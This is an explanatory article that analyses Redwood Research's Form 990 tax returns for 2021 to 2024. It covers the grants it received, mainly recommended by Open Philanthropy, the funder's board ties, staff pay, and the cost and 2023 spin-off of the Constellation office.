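# Redwood Research's Form 990 tax returns and what they show about its funding

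## Redwood Research and how to read its tax returns

Redwood Research, legally Redwood Research Group, Inc., is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that researches AI safety. It dates from 2021. In its 2024 tax return, it described its subject as the risks "that could arise if powerful AI systems act against human interests" and techniques for managing them. It is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charitable, scientific and educational bodies, and donors can deduct their gifts. Nate Thomas, a co-founder, was chief executive for two years, according to his profile on Redwood's website. Buck Shlegeris, who appears in the returns as Michael, now has the job.

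Most of Redwood's money came through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and Asana. GiveWell (2017) dates Open Philanthropy's independence to June 2017. The grants behind these returns predate its renaming as Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays for many of them, so the organization that chose Redwood may not be the one that paid it.

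Constellation is a shared office in Berkeley that Redwood set up and ran. While running it, Redwood listed the Alignment Research Center, MIRI and Open Philanthropy in a job notice among the groups whose people often worked there. By June 2023, professionals from roughly 20 organisations used the office, according to Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Constellation*. Redwood handed the office over in 2023 to a new nonprofit, first called Constellation Research Center and now Constellation Institute. Its chief executive, Thomas, also chairs Redwood's board. Constellation therefore appears in the accounts first as one of Redwood's own programmes and later as a separate organisation, and Redwood's totals for 2022 cover both a research lab and an office that served many other groups.

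### The form and where to find it

A Form 990 is the yearly return in which a US tax-exempt organisation reports its income, spending, assets, governance and top pay. The Internal Revenue Service's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) require an organisation to file the full form if its gross receipts for the year reach $200,000 or its total assets at year-end reach $500,000. Smaller organisations can use a shorter form, and those that normally take in $50,000 or less can send an electronic notice. Redwood took in only $22,060 in 2024, but it had to file a full return because it held $6.56 million in assets.

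Redwood's tax year is the calendar year, so each return is due on 15 May of the following year, and a filer can get an automatic extension on request. The returns therefore lag behind Redwood's current funding. The 2025 return was due in May 2026, before any extension, and the latest one ProPublica lists is for 2024.

ProPublica is a nonprofit newsroom that republishes the IRS's files in a free database, Nonprofit Explorer. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists the main figures from each of the four returns for 2021 to 2024, though ProPublica warns that they may not reflect an amended return. More detailed figures require the full return. Intellispect reproduces much of the 2022 return, and Siviq much of the 2024 return.

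Sites of this kind are useful for the raw figures but unreliable in what they add. GrantExec's *Redwood Research Group Inc* calls Redwood a private foundation that awards about $5.1 million a year. Private foundations file Form 990-PF, whereas Redwood files Form 990 and ticked the box for a public charity. The $5.1 million is for 2023 alone, and most of it was the handover of Constellation. Siviq's formula puts Redwood's top officer pay at 1,462% of revenue. The division is correct, but the percentage is that high only because revenue in 2024 was close to zero.

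### The parts that matter here

The contributions line covers gifts and grants received, but not fees or other income. Contributions made up 99.4% of Redwood's revenue in 2022 and 93.6% in 2023, when it also reported $343,734 in fees for its services.

Redwood has to report its spending in two ways. The first breakdown is by type (salaries, rent, computing, travel and so on), with each type split between programmes, management and fundraising. In 2024 the totals were $2.65 million for programmes, $0.28 million for management and nothing for fundraising. The second is by programme, with a few sentences on each. In 2022 the programmes were Constellation, AI research and a training course called MLAB. The form does not show how much of each type of spending went to each programme. For instance, Redwood spent $2.07 million on occupancy in 2022, but the form does not show how much of that was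 for its own researchers and how much was for Constellation's other users.

The programme descriptions are less reliable than the numbers. Redwood described its AI research in the same words in 2022 and 2024, as work on interpretability and adversarial training that had produced blog posts and "laid the foundation for research projects". Somebody probably copied the text from an earlier return, so it is weak evidence of what the staff were doing in 2024.

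The balance sheet shows what Redwood owned and owed on 31 December. The difference is its net assets, the closest thing in the return to a measure of its reserves. Net assets can include equipment and money owed to Redwood as well as cash, but at the end of 2024 about $6.06 million of Redwood's $6.56 million in assets was cash or savings.

The form asks for the pay of every officer, director and "key employee", and of the five best-paid people outside those groups. ProPublica labels the pay of officers, directors and key employees "executive compensation", which is a poor description of Redwood's figures. For 2024, that figure is $606,075, which covers the pay and benefits of two people, Shlegeris and the chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. The best-paid person in 2022, Daniel Ziegler, was a member of technical staff, so his pay is counted under other salaries.

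Filers attach lettered schedules to the main form, and five of them bear on Redwood:

- Schedule A tests whether an organisation draws its support from a broad enough public to count as a public charity. It adds up several years of contributions and limits how much of a large private donor's giving can count as public support. In 2024 Redwood ticked the box for an organisation still in its first five years, a period in which the IRS does not yet hold a new charity to the test. Its contributions since 2021 add up to $35,281,659 on this schedule.
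- Schedule B lists the large donors.
- Schedule I lists grants that the organisation itself made to others in the United States. Redwood's only entry for 2024 is Constellation.
- Schedule J splits the pay of the best-paid people into salary, bonus, deferred pay and benefits. Redwood reported no bonuses for 2024.
- Schedule O is for explanations in free text. Redwood used it in 2024 to describe how it sets pay: among other things, it looked at offers its staff had received elsewhere and at published salaries from organisations "such as OpenAI".

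These are the headline figures from ProPublica, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Contributions | Total expenses | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90m | $13.90m | $2.34m | $11.56m |
| 2022 | $12.05m | $11.97m | $12.76m | $10.85m |
| 2023 | $10.04m | $9.40m | $12.59m | $8.30m |
| 2024 | $0.02m | $0.01m | $2.92m | $6.50m |

In 2022 and 2023, the change in net assets equals revenue minus expenses. In 2024, it also includes a $1,099,065 increase that Redwood explains on Schedule O only as "Book/tax gaap adjustment" (GAAP is the standard set of US accounting rules).

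### How the figures mislead

Redwood ticked the box for accrual accounting in 2024, and its 2022 balance sheet, with lines for grants receivable and accrued expenses, fits the same method. Under accrual accounting, an organisation records income when it becomes entitled to it and costs when it incurs them, whenever the money moves. A row of that table therefore may not match the cash Redwood received and spent that year. The difference can be large for grants. Under the IRS instructions for Schedule A, an accrual filer that receives a grant payable in future years should report the grant's present value (what the later payments are worth today) in the year it receives the grant.

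Suppose a funder promises a charity $6 million in 2021, in three yearly payments of $2 million. The charity books almost all of it as contributions for 2021. In 2022 and 2023 it books next to nothing from that funder, although $2 million arrives each year. Net assets leap in the first year and then drain away. Anyone who looked only at the contributions line would conclude that the funder had lost interest, when the funder was paying exactly as promised. (A promise with real conditions attached works differently: the charity waits to book it until it has met them.)

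The balance sheet offers a check on how far this distorts Redwood's figures, because promised money that has not yet arrived should appear there as pledges and grants receivable. Redwood reported $15,801 on that line at the end of 2022, $75,586 at the end of 2023 and nothing at the end of 2024. So by the end of 2022 funders had paid almost everything that Redwood had booked. But a funder may have paid a grant up front and meant it to last for several years, which would look the same in the contributions line. A year of low contributions could then be one in which Redwood was spending an earlier grant as the funder intended.

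The number of employees reported on Form 990 is the number of people to whom the organisation gave a wage statement for the year. Someone who worked at Redwood for six weeks in the spring counts the same as someone who stayed all year, so when staff come and go, the reported number can be well above the number at work on any given day. Intellispect lists Redwood as employing 38 people "as of 12/2022", which could be mistaken for a headcount taken in December.

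Redwood reported six employees for 2024. One of them, Fabien Roger, left in July, so unless he came back, at most five of the six were still on staff in December. The count can also understate the size of the team because it leaves out contractors, such as Aryan Bhatt, whom Redwood paid $105,000 that year for "research management."

The wage lines in Siviq's copy of the 2024 return make the count of six employees look even odder. Apart from the $606,075 for Shlegeris and Greenblatt, Redwood recorded $136,144 in salaries for everyone else. That is slightly less than the $141,452 it reported as Roger's pay alone, which leaves nothing for the other three employees. Perhaps they earned very little, or perhaps the bookkeeper put their pay on another line. Either way, dividing the wage bill by the number of reported employees would not show what anyone at Redwood earned.

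Individual pay needs similar care, since the form lists what a person received in the calendar year, not their annual rate. The figure will therefore look low for anyone who joined or left partway through the year. Redwood reported $56,250 each for Thomas, Shlegeris and the chief operating officer, William Zito, in 2021, and about $274,000 each in 2022. This doesn't show that their salaries nearly quintupled, because the 2021 figure may cover only part of the year. For example, it equals three months' pay at $225,000 a year, though other combinations of salary and months would also produce it.

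When someone leaves partway through a year, the opposite happens and their reported pay falls. Ziegler's pay fell from $384,872 in 2022 to $178,673 in 2023 because he had left by the middle of the year; Redwood's note beside his title reads "thru 6/23". Thomas's pay from Redwood also dropped in 2023, to $183,333, but the form lists another $91,091 in a separate column for pay from related organisations. The total of $274,424 is within a hundred dollars of what he received in 2022. Part of his salary had moved to another payer in the year that Constellation separated from Redwood.

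### What the public copy leaves out

The most serious gap in the returns is the donors' names. Redwood has to identify its large contributors to the IRS on Schedule B, but their names are not made public. In the public data for 2024, the word "restricted" replaces the contributors' names, addresses and amounts. The returns therefore show that Redwood received about $35.3 million in four years, but not who gave it. The names have to come from funders' own announcements. Matching an announced grant to a year's contributions is an inference, though sometimes a very strong one, and a grant that nobody announced can't be traced to its funder this way.

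Redwood reported on its 2024 return that no independent accountant had audited its financial statements, or compiled or reviewed them, which are lighter forms of outside work. It did pay $36,162 in accounting fees that year, and its chief executive and its secretary-treasurer went over the return before filing. A small charity with little income may reasonably decide that an audit is not worth the cost, but without one, readers have only Redwood's word for the $1.1 million adjustment to net assets, the least explained number in the four returns. The form's audit question covers one year at a time, so the 2024 answer is no evidence that the accounts for 2021, 2022 or 2023 went unaudited.

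## Who gave the money, 2021 to 2023

Open Philanthropy recommended about 80% of the $35.27 million that Redwood reported in contributions from 2021 to 2023. Two smaller grants make up another 7%. The remaining 13%, about $4.5 million, came in 2021 and doesn't match any of the announcements discussed below.

The returns list no donors, so these shares come from matching Redwood's contributions to announced grants. The two sets of figures agree to the dollar in 2022 and 2023, although they could have differed even if both were accurate, because a recipient may book a grant the year after the funder awards it.

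### Matching the grants year by year

Redwood's contributions for 2022 are the easiest to match to known grants. It reported $11,974,000 for the year, and two grants add up to that amount. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million over 18 months for general support, which Redwood could spend on anything within its mission. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) listed a grant to Redwood of $1,274,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, which was the largest grant in that round.

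The fund asks a panel of "recommenders" to estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and an algorithm turns their estimates into proposed grants. The funders decide how much weight to give each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

The match also shows that Redwood booked the whole $10.7 million of the 18-month grant in 2022, although 18 months from August runs into early 2024. Some of the contributions in the 2022 return were therefore meant to pay for work in 2023. The match rules out other donors too, because even a $100 gift would have made the totals differ.

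For 2023, Redwood reported $9,398,000 in contributions. Open Philanthropy recommended another $5.3 million for general support and $3.0 million for the Constellation office. That leaves $1,098,000, exactly the amount listed for Redwood in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, were the funders in that round, and the fund didn't specify which of them would pay Redwood. It warned that some of the grants on the list might never happen, but the matching amount in Redwood's tax return is good evidence that this one did.

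Open Philanthropy listed the grantee for the $3.0 million as "Constellation", not Redwood. Constellation was still a Redwood project at the time, and without this grant the 2023 match would be $3.0 million short. So Redwood almost certainly booked the money as its own, in the same year that it handed the office over. Open Philanthropy dates the award to June 2023, while the copy of its notice on the Good Ventures website lists May, but both dates fall in the same tax year.

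Redwood reported $13,900,000 in contributions on its 2021 return. Open Philanthropy announced four general-support grants totalling $9,420,000, which does not account for the remaining $4,480,000. An earlier version of the notice, still on the Good Ventures website, lists only two grants totalling $8,790,000, so the other two must have added $630,000.

The $4.48 million can't be an early booking of one of the later grants, because the 2022 and 2023 matches already account for all of those. It also doesn't appear to have come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) doesn't include Redwood among the grantees, though the fund cautioned that it had listed only most of its recommendations. A tally on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, put the fund's total support for Redwood at nearly $1.3 million as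 of July 2022, and the 2022 grant accounts for all of that. The same tally lists just over $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and no donors besides these two, so it apparently omits whoever gave the $4.48 million.

| Year | Contributions | Open Philanthropy | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Left over | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13,900,000 | $9,420,000 | none known | $4,480,000 | 68% |
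| 2022 | $11,974,000 | $10,700,000 | $1,274,000 | $0 | 89% |
| 2023 | $9,398,000 | $8,300,000 | $1,098,000 | $0 | 88% |
| Total | $35,272,000 | $28,420,000 | $2,372,000 | $4,480,000 | 81% |

Leaving out the Constellation grant lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 56% for 2023 and 72% for the three years. Redwood also spent general-support money on the office, so the lower figure is not the share that went to research. If Open Philanthropy also recommended the missing $4.48 million, its share would be 93%.

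### The FTX award

Redwood nearly had another large funder, the FTX Future Fund, which was financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When the fund launched in February 2022, it planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and by 1 September it claimed to have awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff resigned the same day and said they would probably be unable to honour their commitments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

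In spring 2023, two AI safety researchers and several others anonymously published a critique of Redwood. They wrote that the fund had awarded Redwood $6.6 million but that Redwood never received it. The award would have been more than half of what Redwood took in from everyone else that year.

The 2022 return supports the second half of this claim. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn account for all of that year's contributions, so the total can't include even a first instalment from FTX. If Redwood had booked the full award as income, its contributions would have come to about $18.6 million. (It might have booked the award and reversed it before the year ended, which would look the same on the return as never booking it.) The return can't confirm that the fund made the award, because a promise that Redwood never booked wouldn't appear on it. The Future Fund didn't yet exist in 2021, so it can't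 explain that year's gap either.

### What Schedule A adds

On Schedule A of its 2024 return, as reproduced by Siviq, Redwood reported total support of $35,674,338 since 2021, which is its contributions plus about $393,000 in other income. It classed $22,007,094 of this, or 62%, as public support. At first sight, this seems to contradict the finding that Redwood got most of its money on one grantmaker's recommendation.

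The explanation is that the schedule counts gifts from any one private donor only up to 2% of the charity's total support. For Redwood, that limit was $713,487 per donor over the whole period, and Redwood reported $13,274,565 in gifts above it. But gifts from government bodies and other publicly supported charities count in full. The calculation therefore depends on which legal entity sent the money, regardless of who recommended the grant.

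Good Ventures Foundation files as a private foundation, so the limit applies to its gifts. No single private donor can have given more than $13,988,052, which is the excess Redwood reported for all its donors together plus the $713,487 limit for one donor. If Redwood filled in the schedule correctly, Good Ventures Foundation paid for no more than about half of the $28.42 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended.

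The rest probably came through a public charity. A donor-advised fund would fit. The donor puts money into an account at a public charity, which makes grants from it on the donor's advice. Money from the same people can still count as public support if it comes this way. This is why the $13.27 million differs from the Open Philanthropy total, and the difference is no reason to doubt that total.

The Good Ventures website leaves it unclear who paid. It has notices for the $10.7 million grant, the $5.3 million grant, the Constellation grant and the first two grants of 2021, which total $27.79 million. That is about twice what the foundation could have paid if the schedule is right. Each notice describes what Open Philanthropy recommended, and "Good Ventures" may refer loosely to several sources of money.

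Good Ventures Foundation's own tax returns are a better source, because a private foundation has to itemise its grants. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page has the returns, which cover years ending in June. If the August 2022 grant and the Constellation grant were paid promptly, both should be in the return for July 2022 to June 2023. In that return, *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, the foundation reported paying $320.9 million in grants, easily enough to cover both.

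The rounding of the figures also suggests that five donors gave more than the limit, which bears on the missing $4.48 million. Redwood's contributions for 2021, 2022 and 2023 are all whole thousands of dollars, so the individual gifts probably were too. The total from donors over the limit equals the reported excess of $13,274,565 plus $713,487 for each donor. With five donors, the total is exactly $16,842,000. No other number of donors below a thousand gives a whole number of thousands.

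Five private donors probably gave Redwood more than $713,487 each, unless whoever prepared the schedule listed the same donor twice. Tallinn is very likely one and Good Ventures Foundation another. Nobody has named the other three or so. They may have given the missing money from 2021, which is large enough for three such gifts, though some of them may instead have paid for grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. This is a guess based on a rounding pattern, and Redwood could confirm or refute it.

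### The funder's people on the board

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was on Redwood's board from its first year. In the returns on ProPublica, Redwood listed him as treasurer for 2021, as treasurer and chief financial officer for 2022, and as a director until November 2023. Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, first appears in the 2023 return and left the board in August 2024. Redwood paid neither of them. Open Philanthropy therefore had someone on the board for most of the period from Redwood's founding to the summer of 2024, including the years when it recommended all the grants in the table.

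Open Philanthropy disclosed some of its ties to Redwood in its grant notices. On the Constellation page, it mentioned that some of its staff worked from the office it was funding (it also paid Redwood for the space). It named Nick Beckstead as the investigator for the 2021 grants, so the person responsible for assessing Redwood was not Karnofsky, who sat on Redwood's board. The notices of the general-support grants are only a few sentences long and don't mention Karnofsky's seat. Redwood had to list its directors in its public returns, but the first return wasn't due until May 2022, after the first $9.42 million in grants.

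The 2023 critics alleged closer ties than these. They wrote that people who led or governed Redwood had personal relationships, including a marriage, with people who made grants at Open Philanthropy, but they didn't name anyone. One reader asked who the people were, whether the relationships overlapped with the funding decisions, and whether the grantmakers could have influenced those decisions. The critique doesn't answer these questions, so it is hard to tell a serious conflict of interest from the ordinary overlaps of a small field.

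### The argument over conflicts of interest

The critics thought poorly controlled conflicts of interest might partly explain why a young organisation had received so much money. They argued that Redwood had little to show beyond its founders' reputation when Open Philanthropy made its first grant. It went on to receive more than any other nonprofit lab Open Philanthropy had funded, except OpenAI, which got $30 million in 2017. They estimated that Redwood had about 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley, without producing 3.5 times as much. They thought it could have done the same research for $4 million to $8 million over two years.

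They also worried that the relationship gave Redwood less reason to write up its work for outsiders, and outsiders less chance of noticing if Open Philanthropy's judgement was wrong. A lab normally has to publish so that funders can judge it, but Open Philanthropy could learn about Redwood's work from its board seat and from sharing an office.

The critics said they were anonymous for fear of professional harm, and they admitted that readers shouldn't assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. But they showed Redwood a draft and made corrections. Their funding total was also close to the one in Redwood's returns. They counted just over $21 million up to early 2023, while the returns for 2021 and 2022 add up to $25.87 million. The difference is essentially the same $4.48 million that nobody else has traced.

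Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, replied publicly that he agreed with many of the concerns, though not all. He conceded that Redwood's research output was too low, largely because of how he and his colleagues had organised and managed the research. He objected to judging that output against all of Open Philanthropy's $20 million, because about a third of the funding had paid for running Constellation, and the critics changed their text to make this clearer. He also argued that most of Redwood's expected value lay in a future in which it would produce more research per dollar than it had so far. On this view, the early grants paid for building an institution, so the number of papers per dollar is a poor measure of their value.

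None of this addresses the conflicts of interest, as another commenter pointed out at the time. One part of the exchange even supports the critics. According to them, Thomas, who had come to regard Redwood's early scaling as a mistake, wrote that Karnofsky and Cotra had both raised the idea of scaling up. If so, people from the funder helped shape the plans it then paid for.

The best defence of the board seats came from a reader with no stated link to Redwood, who noted that investors routinely join the boards of companies they fund. Many people had blamed FTX's investors for failing to do so. The point about oversight is fair, because Karnofsky could see Redwood's accounts and question its managers as an outside grantmaker could not. But it doesn't answer the objection. An investor who misjudges a company loses money, and so has a reason to be more careful next time. A grantmaker who has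 helped to run a charity lacks that check and may find it awkward to conclude that the charity should get less.

In 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Redwood the largest grant of its round. Its panel was separate from Open Philanthropy, used a different method and allocated Jaan Tallinn's money, so the grant suggests that Redwood's appeal did not depend entirely on its connections to Open Philanthropy. It is weak evidence about the amount Open Philanthropy gave, since Tallinn's grant was about an eighth of the size that year. In a field this small, the panel may well have known Redwood's staff too.

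Other commenters argued about where the money would otherwise have gone. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted that Open Philanthropy would have given much more to other labs if Redwood hadn't existed, because it had enough money but too little time to assess grants. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood and was glad that it existed, replied that Redwood had used up that time too, probably more of it than most grantees because of the board connection. He was disappointed that Open Philanthropy had passed over academics he considered obvious choices. A grantmaker there answered that nobody had turned them down, but that Steinhardt's suggestions had arrived in late 2022, when applications from people FTX had left without funding were taking up all the available time.

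## Staff, research and office costs in 2021 and 2022

Redwood spent $2.34 million in 2021 and $12.76 million in 2022. The comparison exaggerates its growth because Redwood started up partway through 2021 and probably paid most of its staff for only a few months that year.

Redwood paid its three officers $56,250 each in 2021, or $172,358 in total with benefits. Its other employees earned $500,292 in total. Pay made up 29% of spending that year, compared with 40% in 2022. ProPublica doesn't break down the other $1.67 million, which would have included rent, computing, contractors and payroll taxes. Perhaps some early staff worked as contractors before Redwood had a payroll. Longterm Wiki's entry *Redwood Research* dates Redwood's tax-exempt status to September 2021, which is consistent with the officers' $56,250 being three months' pay.

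### How many people worked there

Longterm Wiki also lists ten staff in September 2021, citing ProPublica. ProPublica's page has no employee numbers, so ten may be the size of the team that autumn rather than the number of people who got a wage statement for the year.

Judging by the pay figures, it seems about right. Organizations have to name employees outside the leadership on Form 990 only if they earned more than $100,000, and Redwood named none for 2021. At least five or six people would therefore have shared the $500,292. With the three officers, that makes at least eight or nine employees. There could have been many more if some joined in the last weeks of the year.

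Intellispect lists 38 employees for 2022, but the 2023 critics put the research team at 15 people at its peak, or 20 with interns. The others would have been managers, office staff and people who came and went during the year. Redwood Research advertised in a job notice for an operations manager, a "member experience manager" and a sous chef for Constellation, as well as for researchers and engineers.

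### Pay and how Redwood set it

In 2022, Thomas, Shlegeris and Zito each earned about $274,000, and James Bregan, the head of Constellation's operations, earned $234,234. The five best-paid employees outside the leadership were Daniel Ziegler ($384,872), Tao Lin ($295,571), Ryan Greenblatt ($292,284), Timothy Bauman ($267,761) and Evgenia Nitishinskaya ($212,252). The first three, all technical staff, earned more than any officer.

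That leaves about $2.5 million for the other 29 employees, an average of $86,000. Many of them probably worked at Redwood for only part of the year, and some were interns or office staff, so the average is a poor guide to what a full-time engineer earned.

The critics estimated that a junior or mid-level research engineer at Redwood would earn $150,000 to $250,000 a year, compared with $40,000 to $50,000 for an academic researcher in the Bay Area and $200,000 to $500,000 for a comparable job at a for-profit lab. The 2022 figures are compatible with this. Four technical staff earned more than $250,000, but the form names only the best-paid people, who may well have been more senior than the engineers the critics had in mind. Even Ziegler's pay was well below the top of the for-profit range.

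Redwood's most detailed account of how it set pay is in its 2024 return, as reproduced by Siviq. Redwood based the chief executive's pay on an outside study. For other officers, it looked at pay in similar firms and at reported salaries for machine learning engineers in the Bay Area. For operations and management jobs, it used figures from Payfactors, which collects pay data. It also considered rival offers to its staff and hired a law firm to review the policy. This account probably fits 2022 at least as well as 2024, because by 2024 Redwood no longer paid any officer to run operations.

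The 2022 figures only partly fit the account. Matching rival offers could easily have produced the wide spread among technical staff, where Ziegler earned 81% more than Nitishinskaya. But the pay of the chief executive, chief technology officer and chief operating officer differed by at most $803, and all three had earned exactly the same in 2021. Market data for three different jobs would be unlikely to match so closely. Redwood probably set a common rate for the three and used the outside data to check that it was reasonable.

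### Spending by type in 2022

Pay, benefits and payroll taxes came to $5.50 million, or 43% of the total. The amounts below are from Intellispect, but the last column is inferred because Redwood did not have to explain what it bought.

| Type of spending | Amount | Share | What it probably included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $5.50m | 43% | Researchers, managers and office staff |
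| Occupancy | $2.07m | 16% | Rent and running costs of the Berkeley office |
| Information technology | $1.39m | 11% | Computing for experiments, software |
| Other contractors | $1.26m | 10% | Research help, teaching, office services |
| Office expenses | $1.19m | 9% | Supplies and meals, perhaps some computing |
| Travel | $0.60m | 5% | Trips by staff, visitors and course participants |
| Everything else | $0.75m | 6% | Legal and accounting fees, depreciation, insurance |

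"Everything else" includes $466,939 that Intellispect doesn't itemise. The form has several lines for expenses that an organisation labels itself, and Intellispect probably left those out.

Redwood's 2024 return does not list all of its research computing under information technology. That year Redwood paid $623,121 to DigitalOcean, Lambda and OpenAI for computing and access to models, but its information technology line was only $269,966. Adding the whole of the line for other contractors brings the total to $607,289, still less than the three suppliers received. Some of the computing was therefore almost certainly under office expenses, which came to $569,932 in a year when Redwood spent less than $8,000 on premises. If Redwood kept its books the same way in 2022, some of that year's $1.19 million in office expenses paid for rented computers.

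Redwood's travel spending was high for a lab that reported only $666 for conferences and meetings. It may have paid to bring people to Berkeley for its training course.

### The three programmes

The first programme listed in Redwood's 2022 return is Constellation, where Redwood provided desks, talks, community events and meals for its own researchers and people from other groups.

The research programme covered interpretability and adversarial training. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to work out how it arrives at its output. In adversarial training, researchers look for inputs that make a model fail and train the model on them. Redwood had hoped to use this method to build a system that never generated text in which someone got hurt, but its staff wrote in September 2022 that they had fallen well short.

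MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, was a one-month course for people starting out in AI research. According to Longterm Wiki, the first one was in December 2021 and had 40 participants. In its 2022 return, Redwood still wrote that it had "prepared for" the course. This wording fits 2021 better, so it may also be recycled text, and it doesn't show how much teaching Redwood did in 2022.

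### How much Constellation cost

The critics estimated that about a third of Redwood's money went to Constellation, and Thomas gave the same fraction in his reply. Part III of the form has a space for the cost of each programme, which could be used to check the estimate, but Intellispect reproduces Redwood's three programme descriptions without the amounts. The types of spending give a rough range for Constellation's share, depending on how much of each type is attributed to the office.

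| What counts as the office | Cost in 2022 | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy, plus Bregan's pay and benefits | $2.33m | 18% |
| The above, plus all office expenses | $3.52m | 28% |
| The above, plus all other contractors | $4.78m | 37% |
| The above, plus ten office staff at $86,000 each | $5.64m | 44% |

The bottom row is almost certainly too high, because some of the contractors must have worked on research or teaching, and ten office staff is a generous guess. The top row is probably too low, because it leaves out all the food and everyone who worked for Bregan.

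A third of Redwood's 2022 spending is $4.25 million, which is within the range. To reach that from the figure in the second row, Redwood would have had to spend another $0.74 million on office staff and contractors. An office with its own kitchen and events could easily cost that much to run. But if much of the office expenses went to computing, the gap would be larger and a third would seem high.

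The estimate also depends on which total the one-third share is applied to. The critics applied it to Open Philanthropy's grants, which they put at about $10 million a year, and so assigned roughly $3.3 million a year to the office. That would be 26% of what Redwood actually spent in 2022. They also gave a cumulative figure of $7 million for Constellation, which would be 46% of the $15.1 million Redwood had spent in total by the end of 2022. The $7 million must therefore include money that Redwood had received but not yet spent, unless the office was far more expensive than Thomas and the critics believed.

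The critics said a third of spending went on space for people from outside Redwood, whereas Thomas said it went on running Constellation, where Redwood's own researchers also worked. If those researchers accounted for half of the office's costs, outsiders' share would be only $2.82 million, or 22% of spending, even using the bottom row of the table. A third is believable for the whole office but probably too high for outsiders alone.

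None of these figures includes the full cost of fitting out the building. An organisation records improvements to a rented office as an asset and charges them to expenses gradually, as depreciation. Redwood charged $53,533 of depreciation in 2022 and held $566,095 of property and equipment at the end of the year. Some of that property and equipment was probably office improvements, because Redwood later handed Constellation improvements it valued at $429,955.

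### Who used the office and what they paid

Redwood wrote in its 2022 return that it hosted "a handful of organizations and individuals". By the following June, Open Philanthropy put the number of organisations at roughly 20. The office may have filled up quickly, or Redwood may again have been using an old description.

Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, and Paul Christiano helped run the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. Both men sat on Redwood's three-member board, and staff from their organisations often worked in the office. A low price for desks would therefore have benefited those organisations. But the office was partly meant to support such groups, so a subsidy would not by itself be evidence of favouritism.

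Redwood seems to have subsidised the office almost entirely in 2022. It reported no programme fees or rental income, and $75,894 in other income from unspecified sources. Even if all of that came from people using the office, it would have covered less than 4% of occupancy costs. The contributions line can't include their payments, because two grants account for all of it.

Open Philanthropy did pay for its space, but it may have started paying only in 2023. Alternatively, Redwood may have subtracted users' payments from its office costs instead of recording them as income. In that case, users paid more than the return shows, and the office cost more to run than the figures above show.

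In 2023, Redwood reported programme revenue of $343,734, made up of $336,961 in receipts from its activities and $6,773 that it classed on Schedule A as investment income. The most likely source of the receipts is desk fees, though Redwood didn't label them as such. It also reported $293,363 in other income, again without an explanation.

The new Constellation organisation also collected fees in 2023, and its return for that year lists $1,062,306 in programme revenue, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits. Together with Redwood's $336,961, that is about $1.4 million, or two-thirds of what Redwood spent on occupancy in 2022. Some of it may have been for services other than desks, but users were probably paying a substantial part of the office's costs by the end of 2023. A year earlier, Redwood's donors had apparently paid for almost everything.

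### A possible office lease on the balance sheet

At the end of 2022, Redwood reported $3.23 million in "other assets" and $3.12 million in "other liabilities". An office lease would explain why the two are so close. Under US accounting rules, a tenant with a long lease generally records its right to use the building as an asset and its future rent as a liability. At the rate Redwood spent on occupancy in 2022, $3.12 million would be about a year and a half of payments, which is a reasonable amount to have left on a lease.

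The problem with this explanation is that a lease liability normally falls as the tenant pays rent, and Redwood's liabilities did not fall. Its total liabilities were $2.96 million at the end of 2021, and its other liabilities alone were $3.12 million at the end of 2022 and $3.67 million at the end of 2023. Redwood would have had to rent more space or extend the lease to keep the figure from falling. It may have done so, since the number of groups in the office seems to have grown.

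Schedule D, which gives details of balance sheet items, could settle the question. In 2024 Redwood labelled its other assets there "due to/from Constellation", but that balance was much smaller, at $426,334, and came after the two organisations had separated, so it doesn't show what the $3.23 million was in 2022. A lease is still the best guess. The answer makes little difference to Redwood's reserves, because the two entries nearly cancel out, adding only $106,756 to net assets of $10.85 million.

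## The 2023 separation of Constellation and the smaller Redwood since

Redwood's total expenses hardly changed between 2022 ($12.76 million) and 2023 ($12.59 million). But the 2023 total included $5.10 million in grants to other organisations, nearly all of it from the handover of Constellation, while Redwood made no grants in 2022. Excluding grants, its spending fell by 41% in 2023, to $7.49 million, and then to $2.24 million in 2024. The 2023 breakdown comes from the prior-year columns in Siviq's copy of the 2024 return.

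| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $5.50m | $3.71m | $0.84m |
| Other running costs | $7.26m | $3.78m | $1.40m |
| Running costs in total | $12.76m | $7.49m | $2.24m |
| Grants to other organisations | $0 | $5.10m | $0.68m |
| Total expenses | $12.76m | $12.59m | $2.92m |

### What Redwood handed over in 2023

According to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, Redwood described its grant to Constellation as the transfer of a $4,341,360 grant "restricted for use for Constellation" and other assets that belonged to the new organisation. If Redwood's grant made up all of the $4,895,655 in gifts and grants that Constellation reported in its first return, the other assets were worth $554,295.

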